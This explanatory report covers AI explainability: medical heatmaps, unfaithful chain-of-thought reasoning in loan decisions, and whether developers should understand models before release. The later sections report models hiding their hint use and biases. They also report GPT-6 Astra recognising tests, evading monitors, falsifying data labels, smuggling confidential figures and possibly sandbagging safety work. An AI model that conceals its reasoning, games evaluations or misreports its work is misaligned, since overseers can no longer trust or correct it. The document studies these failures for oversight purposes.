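The heatmaps recovered about 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost to the biased models. The 95% confidence interval for that improvement ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heatmaps may have had no effect, made performance slightly worse or reversed more than half of the loss. Some heatmaps highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as bones when the model was responding to age, but most clinicians did not use this clue. They were judging written cases in an online survey, and radiologists might have read the heatmaps better, but the participants were the kind of professionals who would use such a system on a ward.

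Heatmaps are also unreliable as descriptions of the model. *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun et al., 2021) ran eight methods through tests that included scrambling the network's weights and retraining it, and every method failed at least one test. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022) compared seven methods with radiologists' markings and found all seven worse than a human at locating abnormalities, especially small or irregular ones. The second result is harder to interpret, because a heatmap that misses an abnormality may misrepresent the network or may correctly show that the network relied on another part of the image.

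An explanation that looks right may make doctors less careful. In *Care to Explain? AI Explanation Types Differentially Impact Chest Radiograph Diagnostic Performance and Physician Trust in AI*, Prinster and colleagues (2024) showed 220 physicians chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI system. Some saw the relevant area marked on the image, and others saw similar images from past cases. When the advice was right, accuracy was 92.8% with the marked area and 85.3% with the past cases. Neither type of explanation protected physicians from wrong advice, with accuracy falling to 23.6% with the marked area and 26.1% with the past cases. Every participant saw some explanation, so the study doesn't show how they would have done with none.

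Research on skin cancer is more encouraging. Chanda and colleagues built a system that explains its diagnosis of a mole in dermatologists' terms, pointing to features such as an irregular network of pigment. In their 2024 study of 116 dermatologists, adding explanations to the AI increased the dermatologists' confidence and trust but did not significantly improve their accuracy. Trust rose most when the explanation matched the dermatologist's own reasoning, which is a measure of plausibility. In a 2025 study of 76 dermatologists, explanations raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points compared with standard AI. These explanations may have done better than a coloured patch on an X-ray because a dermatologist can check for an irregular network by looking at the mole again.

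Other recent studies measure whether doctors follow the advice, not whether they should. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician-friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision behaviour* (2025) asked 63 physicians how much blood to prepare for surgery, before and after they saw an AI recommendation. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely), they averaged 0.50 with the recommendation alone, 0.61 with a SHAP chart, and 0.73 with the chart and a written clinical explanation. A hospital would welcome that increase if the model were right, but if it were wrong, adding the written explanation would do the most harm because doctors would follow the bad advice more closely.

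This is more pressing with language models, which attach fluent reasoning to almost every answer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Those who could consult error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those whose advice contained deliberate mistakes in half of the cases scored 73.3%. The trial was small and had no group that saw the answers without the reasoning, so it cannot isolate the effect of the explanations. But it suggests that training and a written rationale are not enough to make doctors catch the errors.

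### Explanations for patients

No US device rule gives patients anything like the notice that a lender must send after refusing credit. The FDA's draft guidance recommends plain-language labelling about a device's purpose, risks and limitations for patients who operate the device or make decisions from its output. A patient whose doctor uses the device may never learn that AI was involved. If she does, she can't learn from the summary on the FDA's website why the device found nothing wrong with her, because the summary describes the product only in general.

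There appears to be no good evidence on whether explanations help patients notice an incorrect result. Researchers have mostly tested explanations on clinicians, and studies with patients have mostly measured trust or preference, which a plausible but wrong explanation could also increase. A trial could give two groups of patients results that include some known errors, one group with explanations and one without, and compare how many in each group ask for a second opinion.

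Patients have an advantage over loan applicants because someone can often check the answer directly. If LumineticsCore misses a diabetic patient's eye disease, a specialist can find it by examining her retina, without knowing how the device reached its result. A useful explanation for her might therefore focus less on the model and more on when to seek that examination. For example, it could include the fact that the device missed about one in eight people with the disease, and advice not to wait a year if her sight changes.

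## Do language models report their real reasons?

A lender that uses a language model to assess applications can ask it why it refused someone and get a clear explanation. On average, these explanations help a reader predict how the model will treat similar cases. But they often leave out a factor that changed the decision, and a reader cannot tell from the text when this has happened.

The program that produces a feature attribution has to run the model, so even an inaccurate attribution depends on how the model behaves. A language model writes its own explanation as it writes everything else, by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. Its training data contains many examples of people explaining why they refused a loan, so it can write a convincing reason for refusing almost any applicant, whatever the actual cause. Developers mainly reward models for answers that are correct or that people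 like, and neither reward requires an explanation to match the calculation behind the answer.

Many models write a chain of thought, a series of steps before the answer. Others give a self-explanation with the answer or after it. There is more reason to think a chain of thought is faithful, because each word depends on the words before it, so the steps can influence the answer. But the application is also part of the model's input, so a detail in it can affect the answer without appearing in the steps.

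### The hint experiment

Researchers can test whether a model reports its real reasons by adding a cue to a question and checking whether the model's explanation mentions it. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) introduced this test, using cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The models' answers shifted towards the cues, but their chains of thought did not mention them.

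Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a large version of the test on 12 models that anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, then answered them again with a hint pointing to a randomly chosen wrong answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believed the answer was C. If the model switched from A to C, Young counted the hint as having influenced it. Another language model then read the chain of thought and judged whether the tested model had acknowledged relying on the hint.

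Some answers may have changed by chance. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can give different answers and explanations to the same question, and that tests of faithfulness don't account for this. Young reduced the problem by setting the models to choose the most likely word each time.

The best-known figures on how often models disclose their use of hints come from Anthropic's 2025 paper *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, it mentioned the hint in its chain of thought 25% of the time. The rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 39%. Young also describes the paper's finding that when training led models to exploit hints more often, they still mentioned the hints in their reasoning less than 2% of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which a model wrote that it saw no hints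 in a question, though its answer followed one.

Young's rates were higher, at 70% overall, but they varied from 40% to 90% between models and depended heavily on the type of hint.

| What the hint told the model | Share of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this was the answer | 53.9% |
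| Data attached to the question listed this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

A loan file can contain cues like the first two, which the models' reasoning acknowledged least often. One example is a note that a colleague turned the applicant down last year. The rates also depend on how acknowledgment is judged. A different method, which combined a keyword search with a panel of three other models, gave an overall rate of 83% for the same answers.

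An applicant would usually see only the model's final answer, which reveals less than its reasoning. By a rough keyword count, Young found mentions of the hint in about 88% of the chains of thought but only 29% of the final answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found this gap between reasoning and final answer most often with hints about an earlier answer and least often with hints from an expert.

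*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It may describe several real influences correctly and omit one, just as a denial letter may list four reasons and omit a fifth. A low score therefore does not mean everything in the text is false. But the hint was the only difference between the two versions of the question, so when it changed the answer, a text that did not mention it left out the reason that mattered most to the outcome.

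### Whether newer models are more faithful

Some newer models acknowledge hints more often than older ones from the same family, but there is no clear general improvement. DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 39% in Anthropic's test and 75% in Young's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible changes to the model. Within Young's study, where comparisons are fairer, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scored 90% against R1's 75%, and Qwen3.5-27B scored 68% against 56% for QwQ-32B, an earlier model from the same family.

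A harder test from August 2026 gave less encouraging results. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) asked 15 downloadable models about contested issues, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. They also supplied evidence of the user's views, either in the user's message or in material that a software tool returned, such as the user's emails. Some versions summarised the user's views, while others left the model to infer them. The researchers then checked whether the model's reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to those views.

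All 15 models recorded this less often when the evidence came from a tool, and less often when they had to infer the views. Gema and colleagues also calculated how often an answer followed the user's views with no record of the decision:

unrecorded share = share that follow the user's views × (1 − share of those that record it)

If half of the answers follow the user's views and the reasoning records this in 60% of them, the unrecorded share is 20% of all answers (0.5 × 0.4). The unrecorded share was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for evidence from tools than for evidence in the user's message. Instructing the models to attribute every relevant fact to its source narrowed this gap in seven of them, but in four of those seven this was mainly because they became worse at recording the influence of the user's message. An AI agent at a lender would probably fetch credit reports and bank statements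 through tools, so its work resembles the harder conditions in this test more than it resembles a hint in an exam question.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra, a closed model released in September, is less likely to include incriminating information than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Astra has more control over what it writes there. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so it may not apply to an ordinary loan decision. But it is a reason not to assume that more capable models will report their reasons more fully.

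Hint tests also become less informative as models improve, because stronger models follow the hints less often. In its report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic admitted that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness" (quoted in Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*).

### Evidence from inside models

In a few cases, researchers have compared a model's account with its internal calculation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the calculation estimated the total, and another determined that the last digit was 5, because 6 plus 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The model had not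 used that method. It had probably learned to describe addition from people's written explanations, and learned to do addition separately.

In another case, the researchers asked for five times the cosine of 23,423, rounded down, and told the model they had got 4. The model worked backwards from 4 to a cosine of 0.8, then presented 0.8 as though it had calculated the cosine. A model that decides to refuse a loan could construct its reasons in the same way. Both examples come from one model and prompts the researchers chose, so they do not show how common such mismatches are.

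Models may do some of their reasoning without writing it down. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a commentary on Anthropic's safety report for a later model, lists this as a main weakness of chain-of-thought monitoring.

Deployers cannot yet find a model's real reasons by looking inside it. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected examples of unexpected behaviour by language models and asked an AI agent to predict whether a particular change to the prompt would alter the behaviour. Three tools for reading a model's internal activity did not make the agent's predictions more accurate. The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never showed that the first caused the second.

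### Decisions about loans, jobs and immigration

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for facts that change a model's decisions without appearing among its stated reasons. They tested seven models, mostly from 2025, as loan officers, recruiters and university admissions staff. The loan test used 2,500 synthetic applications. A language model wrote two versions of an application that differed in one attribute, and the researchers counted how often the decision flipped in each direction. If the attribute made no difference, chance flips should go both ways about equally often. They reported an attribute only if the flips were lopsided and the model cited it as a reason in no more than 30% of the flipped cases.

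| Version of the loan application | Model | Approval rate compared with the other version |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant from an ethnic minority | Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0 points higher |
| Signs of proficient English | Gemma 3 27B | 4.8 points higher |
| Formal tone | Gemma 3 27B | 4.4 points higher |
| Applicant from a minority religion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.7 points higher |
| Female applicant | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.8 points higher |

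In one pair, the applications differed only in a sentence about religion. Claude Sonnet 4 treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one version, but in the other it judged that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither explanation mentioned religion. A denial letter based on the first explanation would have looked correct to the applicant.

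One such pair could be a coincidence, because a model may decide the same application differently on another run. The overall difference of 3.7 points, or about 93 extra approvals in 2,500 applications, is stronger evidence. But the effects are modest, the applications are artificial, and changing one attribute can accidentally alter others. The study does not measure what share of explanations are faithful, since it reports only attributes that the models rarely cited. In many other cases, they did cite the attribute that affected the decision. But the test counts an attribute as cited even if the explanation dismisses it. Grok 4.1 Fast often noted applicants' demographics and called them irrelevant to lending, so the test may have missed some effects of demographics on its decisions.

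*Thought Branches* (2025), which examined how a small model screened résumés, similarly notes that the effects of ethnicity and gender are "virtually never mentioned" in chains of thought. In *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025), language models of the GPT-3.5 generation stated that gender should not influence immigration decisions, but their choices slightly favoured women, as human decisions did. That study compared the models' decisions with their general statements about what should matter, not with their explanations of each case.

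*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) asked four small models whether each detail about an applicant or company would raise, lower or not affect a prediction, then compared the answers with the models' SHAP values on three financial tasks, including loan repayment. On average, the two agreed between 25% and 57% of the time, depending on the model and the prompt, while guessing would have been right 33% of the time. These results are weak evidence about stronger models. The questions were also about each detail's general effect, so a model could have been wrong about the overall pattern but right about a particular applicant. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, a related study of about 396,000 loan records by most of the same researchers, also found that self-explanations often failed to match SHAP values.

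A language model can misreport the reasons for a decision even when it is given them. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* tested how well language models put SHAP results into words. When the models got wrong whether a fact counted for or against a person, they usually presented a favourable fact as a reason for the adverse decision. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this with 3% of the favourable facts, and some other models did it with more than half. Some errors came from the model's assumptions about what a fact meant, and others from distorting the facts to fit the outcome.

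### When a model's explanation helps

Mayne and colleagues make the best case for self-explanations. They gave 18 models short descriptions of people and asked, for example, whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to leave. Other language models then tried to predict each model's answer for a similar person who differed in one or two details. They made one prediction without seeing the model's explanation of its first answer and another after reading it. The benefit of the explanation is the share of possible improvement that it delivers:

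gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, they remove 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, which counts as a 30% gain. The measured gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so the explanations contained information about how the models decided.

Much of that information may have been common sense, however. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the model's own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes. In all five families, the substitutes gave about nine-tenths of the benefit. The small remaining advantage is evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outsider lacks. But a lender could get most of the benefit by asking a different model to guess why the first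 one refused an applicant, and few people would accept that guess as a statement of reasons.

Between about 6% and 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men. But changing a person's sex or race did not make misleading explanations more common in the income-prediction task, so these failures do not all come from hidden social bias.

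Reasoning text is also more trustworthy when the model needs it to reach the answer, according to two 2025 studies cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026). In a long calculation, for example, the model may need to write down an intermediate result to use it later. The paper also cites later work showing that models can keep writing steps long after settling on an answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested whether individual steps were necessary to the answers of 16 leading models. For general-purpose models, fewer than 18% of steps were necessary. For OpenAI's o4-mini, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, the figure was 74% to 88% on five of six tasks but 24% on medical questions.

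A model can probably refuse a loan based on a dozen facts without writing anything down, so this reassurance may be weakest for the decisions people most want explained. Even when a model needs to write out steps, they can leave out some of its reasons. It might need to calculate an applicant's ratio of debt to income and still be influenced by her religion when it decides whether the ratio is too high.

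### What a lender can tell a refused applicant

A lender has the same duty to give accurate reasons whether a person or a language model drafts its letters. If the lender asks its model why the model refused an applicant and copies the reply into a letter, it has a plausible explanation but no evidence that these were the real reasons. If it asks again days later, the model generates a new explanation, which may give different reasons. Keeping the original chain of thought gives an investigator something to examine, but someone still has to test whether it reflects how the model reached its decision.

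A lender can test a model's stated reason by changing the facts and running the model again. Suppose a language model refuses the applicant with eight credit lines on file and gives her card balances as the reason. The lender submits her application 30 times, and the model refuses it 27 times. With much lower balances, it still refuses 26 times, so the stated reason is probably wrong. With the two closed credit lines removed, it refuses only three times. The lender can now defend the closed lines as the reason for the refusal, and the applicant should check them for errors.

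Experiments of this kind can be cheap. Karvonen and colleagues used an AI agent to run 5 to 15 of them on each behaviour, typically with 30 responses per experiment, for about $1 to $2 in total. They also trained models to predict whether a change to the prompt would alter their own behaviour, and the models could do this for new kinds of prompt too. A lender could use such predictions to decide what to test first, but running the changed application through the model is more reliable.

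Finding an omitted reason is harder than checking a stated one. A scorecard has a fixed list of factors, but a decision based on a written application could also depend on its tone or a passing mention of a church. A lender could not detect a 3.7-point effect of religion by testing one refusal. It would need thousands of paired applications, as Arcuschin and colleagues used, and it would have to think of testing for religion. US law prohibits credit discrimination on grounds of religion, so a refusal letter could omit the very reason that made the refusal unlawful.

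If the lender rents the model from another company, that company may update it without keeping the old version available, so later tests would be run on a different model.

The duty to give accurate reasons therefore does not bar lenders from using language models, but it makes it risky to use an untested one to refuse applicants. A lender could avoid much of this risk by using the model only to extract figures from an applicant's documents and letting a scorecard decide. The scorecard would provide the actual reasons for the decision, and the applicant or a member of staff could check the extracted figures against the documents.

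## Should developers have to understand an advanced model before releasing it?

No leading AI developer appears to have promised to withhold a model it cannot explain. Some researchers want this to be a rule for the most capable models, because a model could pass every test of its behaviour and still act differently after release. But nobody yet knows how a developer would prove that it understands its model.

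### The case for testing understanding

Hubinger (2023), an AI safety researcher, proposed in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* testing the developer as well as the model. The developer would have to show that it knows what kind of model its training produced and why, and the standard would rise as the model became more capable. Hubinger did not insist on any particular method and wanted to keep behavioural tests too.

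His main worry is a model that behaves well only because it recognises a test. Hidden abilities are easier to expose than false good behaviour, because a developer can train the model on a task and reward every improvement. Training does not expose false good behaviour in the same way, since a model that behaves well in order to pass earns the same rewards as one that would behave well anyway. Testers also cannot recreate every situation. A model could wait to misbehave until it sees a signal they cannot fake, such as the answer to a code-breaking problem that no existing computer can solve. If a trustworthy model and a deceptive one would both pass a test 99% of the time, passing is almost no evidence of which one the developer has.

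Amodei (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar case two years later in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He called it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how very powerful systems work. He hopes that interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, will produce something like a brain scan that reveals deception and other faults before release. In an early trial at Anthropic, one team planted a fault in a model and several other teams found it, some using interpretability tools.

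### Models that notice they are being tested

Recent models often recognise tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model in September, includes results from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that looked for deception and sabotage. In 41.1% of samples, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At Astra's highest setting, the figure was 50.6%. Astra rarely misbehaved, but Apollo concluded that this was not substantial evidence about its alignment, meaning whether it tries to do what people want.

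Awareness of a test can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges that didn't make clear whether it could use the internet, and Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. Its reasoning often included the possibility that the environment was fake, so it might not have made those attacks in a real one.

OpenAI tried to account for models recognizing that they were being tested when it reran old internal coding tasks with Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had about 57% fewer serious violations than Sol, even after OpenAI excluded cases where either model's reasoning mentioned a test. That is encouraging, but the models may have recognized other tests without mentioning them in their reasoning.

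Tests can miss problems even if a model is not trying to fool anyone. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff using a long-running model found failures that the company's pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and built new tests before restoring limited use.

### Whether interpretability could detect deception

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once thought that interpretability could make powerful AI reliably safe. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025), he argues that it probably cannot. Interpretability tools miss things, and researchers have no known correct answers to check the results against. Finding signs of deception is also much easier than proving there are none. A researcher who understood 99% of a model could not be sure the rest was harmless, and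 a capable model might learn to arrange its calculations so that the tools misread them.

One reader replied that a developer could run only the part of the model it understood. Another answered that existing explanations accounted for at most about 20–50% of even the tiny parts of models researchers had studied. Nanda added that a supposedly understood part could still carry information the explanation left out.

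Nanda argues against relying on interpretability alone. He does not think behavioural tests are reliable enough for very advanced AI either, and he recommends combining imperfect methods that fail in different ways. If behavioural tests miss 20% of deceptive models and an internal check independently misses half, using both would miss 10%. His argument supports requiring some internal evidence before release, but not treating it as proof of safety. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda explained that the team had stopped trying to understand models completely and now worked on narrower problems where it could measure success.

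### Understandable neurons

Two findings from late 2026 make understanding the inside of a model look less hopeless. A neuron is a small unit in a network that produces a number. Researchers had long found neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things, and the best-known one responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, which would make individual neurons a poor guide to what a network is doing.

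In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that researchers had misread this evidence. The cat-and-car neuron was responding to a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neurons in one language model have one main job when positive and negative signals are counted separately. He presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

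In November, researchers at Anthropic found that neurons rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, then tested whether neurons were useful for safety work. Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained for the job. An auditor also used them to help find hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into models, partly by comparing each neuron before and after that training. A developer could run such a comparison before release, but it might not help with a fault already in the original model.

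This is still far from explaining a decision. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) describes an earlier test in which Cammarata's colleagues switched off all but the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in each layer of a model. The model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. A model with 40 such layers would still use 12,800 neurons for each word or part of a word, or 6.4 million neuron readings over a 500-word loan application. Even if every neuron had a correct label, someone would have to work out how the neurons combined to produce a refusal.

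Larger models are harder to understand. inneratom-ai tested 23 models and found that larger ones needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. The largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed about 20 times as many neurons per word as the smallest. According to *Media Monitor*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

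### The lack of an agreed standard

A regulator could not just require a developer to "understand" its model, because the developer could claim to understand it on very little evidence. Hubinger considered several possible tests of understanding and found problems with all of them.

| Test | What the developer would do | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Causal scrubbing | Scramble the parts of the model that its explanation treats as irrelevant, and check that the output stays the same | It could pass by calling every part relevant |
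| Auditing game | Find faults that another team has planted in models | This tests the developer's tools more than its understanding of its own model |
| Prediction | Predict how the model will behave in new situations | It could train a similar model and copy its answers, and success on ordinary cases may not carry over to dangerous ones |
| Removing data | Fix a fault only by deleting training data, without adding any | Retraining a leading model each time would cost too much |

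Some of these problems may be solvable. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, was experimenting with a version of causal scrubbing that penalises long explanations and lets an opponent look for parts of the model that the explanation wrongly omits. But no test has become an accepted standard.

In 2025, Amodei opposed a law that would make developers understand a model before releasing it because, he said, it was unclear what such a law should require. He preferred to make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before release. Disclosure would let outsiders compare companies, but a company could comply by reporting that it had learned very little about its model.

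As another starting point, Hubinger suggested that developers might only have to explain each failure after it happens, if AI advances slowly enough. This is easier to check because there is a particular event to explain. It would in effect become a condition for release if developers had to explain one model's failures before releasing the next. But Hubinger acknowledged that explanations would come too late for an irreversible failure.

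### The cost of waiting

Requiring full understanding could delay new models for years. In 2025, Amodei expected interpretability to become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years, but he thought extremely powerful systems could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic had the less ambitious goal of being able to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

Waiting could also be dangerous. Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that the best argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people need them to defend against other AI. Models are becoming better than humans at breaking into computer systems, and defenders have a short time to secure critical systems with the best available models. If only the careful developers waited, attackers might get more capable models from those who didn't.

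Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replies that this must not excuse recklessness. He wants governments to turn companies' voluntary safety commitments into widely mandated standards that outside auditors could enforce, so that careful companies would not be the only ones to slow down. Amodei wants to restrict exports of AI chips to China. He thinks this could give democracies a lead of a year or two, and they could use part of that time to work on interpretability. A rule on general release could also let a developer give selected security teams early access, though this would not help if the model was dangerous even in their hands.

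### Whether a model's reasoning can be monitored

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) made the more modest proposal that developers measure how well an overseer can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought. About 40 researchers wrote the paper, including Pachocki and others from leading AI companies. The chain of thought doesn't have to be fully faithful for this purpose, because it can omit many influences on an answer and still reveal a plan to cheat.

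Korbak and colleagues base their case on how most current models work. A model can do only a limited number of calculation steps for each word it writes. To reason for longer, it must write something down and read it back, so some of its reasoning on a hard task must pass through the text. On an easy task, its reasoning may not appear in the text at all. They also warn that models may learn to hide their reasoning, and that new designs may let models do more of it without words.

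Developers would publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. If monitorability fell during training, they might go back to an earlier version. They might also accept a small fall in return for much better alignment. Korbak and colleagues set no minimum level of monitorability, and they do not want developers to put it above everything else.

It is still difficult to measure how well a model's written reasoning can be monitored. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes easily computed scores for legibility (whether a reader can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether it includes the steps needed to reach the answer). High scores on both would not rule out an influence on the answer that the model never wrote down.

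### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI followed much of this advice with Astra. It measured monitorability, reported a substantial decrease and released the model anyway. In the tests, a second model read Astra's chain of thought and judged whether Astra had, for example, cheated on a task. The score depended on how often this monitor caught the behaviour and how often it correctly found none, so a monitor that flagged everything would score badly.

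Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol mostly because it wrote shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly empty. It could also do much more without writing any reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's tests suggest that the length of tasks a model can complete this way may have grown about tenfold.

A monitor that saw only the models' actions and answers did better with Astra than with Sol, but this was not always reassuring. In one test, both models smuggled out confidential figures, and Astra was easier to catch because it hid them less well.

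Fortune (2026) reported that some safety researchers worried a new design was making Astra's reasoning harder to monitor. Pachocki replied that he expected monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to the design.

OpenAI justified the release by pointing to Astra's better behaviour in alignment tests, and extended its monitoring to outside customers whenever the model uses tools. These results are evidence, but they cannot fully make up for weaker monitoring, because a developer needs monitoring partly to find out whether a model behaves well only when it recognises a test. Astra recognised tests more often than earlier models did.

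### What companies commit to

OpenAI comes closest to requiring that a model be explainable before use in the same system card, where it says it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit". It does not give the limit, and it allows an exception if it finds new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations. Pachocki similarly promises that OpenAI will hold back further scaling "as needed". OpenAI does require a model to pass a test before staff can use it, but the test checks the model's alignment, not whether anyone can explain it.

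Other developers have used internal evidence without making it a condition of release. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic suppressed patterns in the model's internal activity associated with recognising a test, then checked whether the model behaved worse. Nanda cites this work as a case where a simple technique worked better than complex ones. This check addresses Hubinger's concern directly, but it answers only one question about the model. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework proposed monitoring models' written reasoning for signs of scheming, and left what to do when this stopped working for further research.

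### A change that OpenAI had not explained

When OpenAI released Astra, it had measured the model's greater control over its chain of thought but had not found the cause. OpenAI reported that this control grew especially during reinforcement learning, unlike in earlier models, and that it rose along with Astra's ability to work without written reasoning. The company was fairly confident that it had not caused the change by grading the written reasoning directly, and quite confident that the model's design was not responsible. If a regulator applied Hubinger's after-the-fact standard to this change, OpenAI would still have to explain it, even though it built and trained the model.

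A model that controls its written reasoning can hide more from its monitors. When OpenAI told Astra to deliberately underperform on tests, monitors built to detect this could miss it.

Before Astra's release, the UK AI Security Institute tested the model and found no cases of it sabotaging AI safety research. Days after the launch, the AI news publication Transformer quoted Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as saying he was "very worried" that Astra was deliberately doing poor work on safety tasks it disliked.

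A developer could test this worry by giving a model matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as work to make models more capable, and comparing the scores. Like a counterfactual explanation, a gap would show that the description affected the scores, but not how.

OpenAI's system card includes a comparison of this kind by Apollo. In a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. When the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm welfare, Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs; at the earlier rate, it would have done so in about 34. The warning evidently made a difference, but the comparison does not show why Astra falsified labels without it.

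Requiring developers to understand a model before release would help with hidden faults of this kind only if it led them to look for unknown faults as well as explain the ones they had already found.

### Outside auditors

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as OpenAI has, must send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model by the time they put it on the market. The report covers tests, safeguards and outside evaluations, and includes five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, according to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). The samples let an outsider check how a company graded a test, but they may reveal little about why the model behaved as it did.

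Outside evaluators may also have little time. According to OpenAI, Apollo tested a near-final version of Astra for three days, and on two of those days it had high-volume access to a version with a readable chain of thought. Apollo could not read GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought, so it compared Astra's awareness of being tested with that of the older GPT-5.5. An auditor with more time and access could check how far monitorability had fallen. It could also ask OpenAI what its limit is and what it would do if its next model crossed that limit.

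## When is blocking unexplainable systems worth the cost?

A rule that blocks unexplainable systems has little downside if an interpretable model would be nearly as accurate. It does the most good if people harmed by a wrong decision are unlikely to notice the mistake or sue over it. Credit scoring often meets both conditions. Medical imaging is less likely to meet the first, because neural networks have made large gains in reading images.

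### Acting before or after harm

Liability makes whoever causes harm pay for it afterwards, while safety regulation sets conditions beforehand. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) compared the two by asking who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and how much each approach costs to run.

In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell put the argument into a formula. A company spends *x* on care, and the chance of harm, *p*(*x*), falls as it spends more. If the harm would cost *h*, the best level of care for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. A company that faces only lawsuits instead minimises

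*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

where *q* is the chance that a victim sues and *y* is the most the company can pay. It takes too little care if victims might not sue or if the harm could exceed its assets.

Suppose a wrong refusal costs an applicant $2,000 and one in 1,000 wrongly refused applicants successfully sues. The lender then has only as much reason to prevent a wrong refusal as if it cost the applicant $2. In *liability for accidents* (2008), Shavell notes that courts could offset this by dividing the damages by the chance of liability, which here would mean awarding $2 million. Even if every applicant who won her case received her losses plus the US maximum of $10,000 in punitive damages, the lender would expect to pay only $12 for each wrong refusal.

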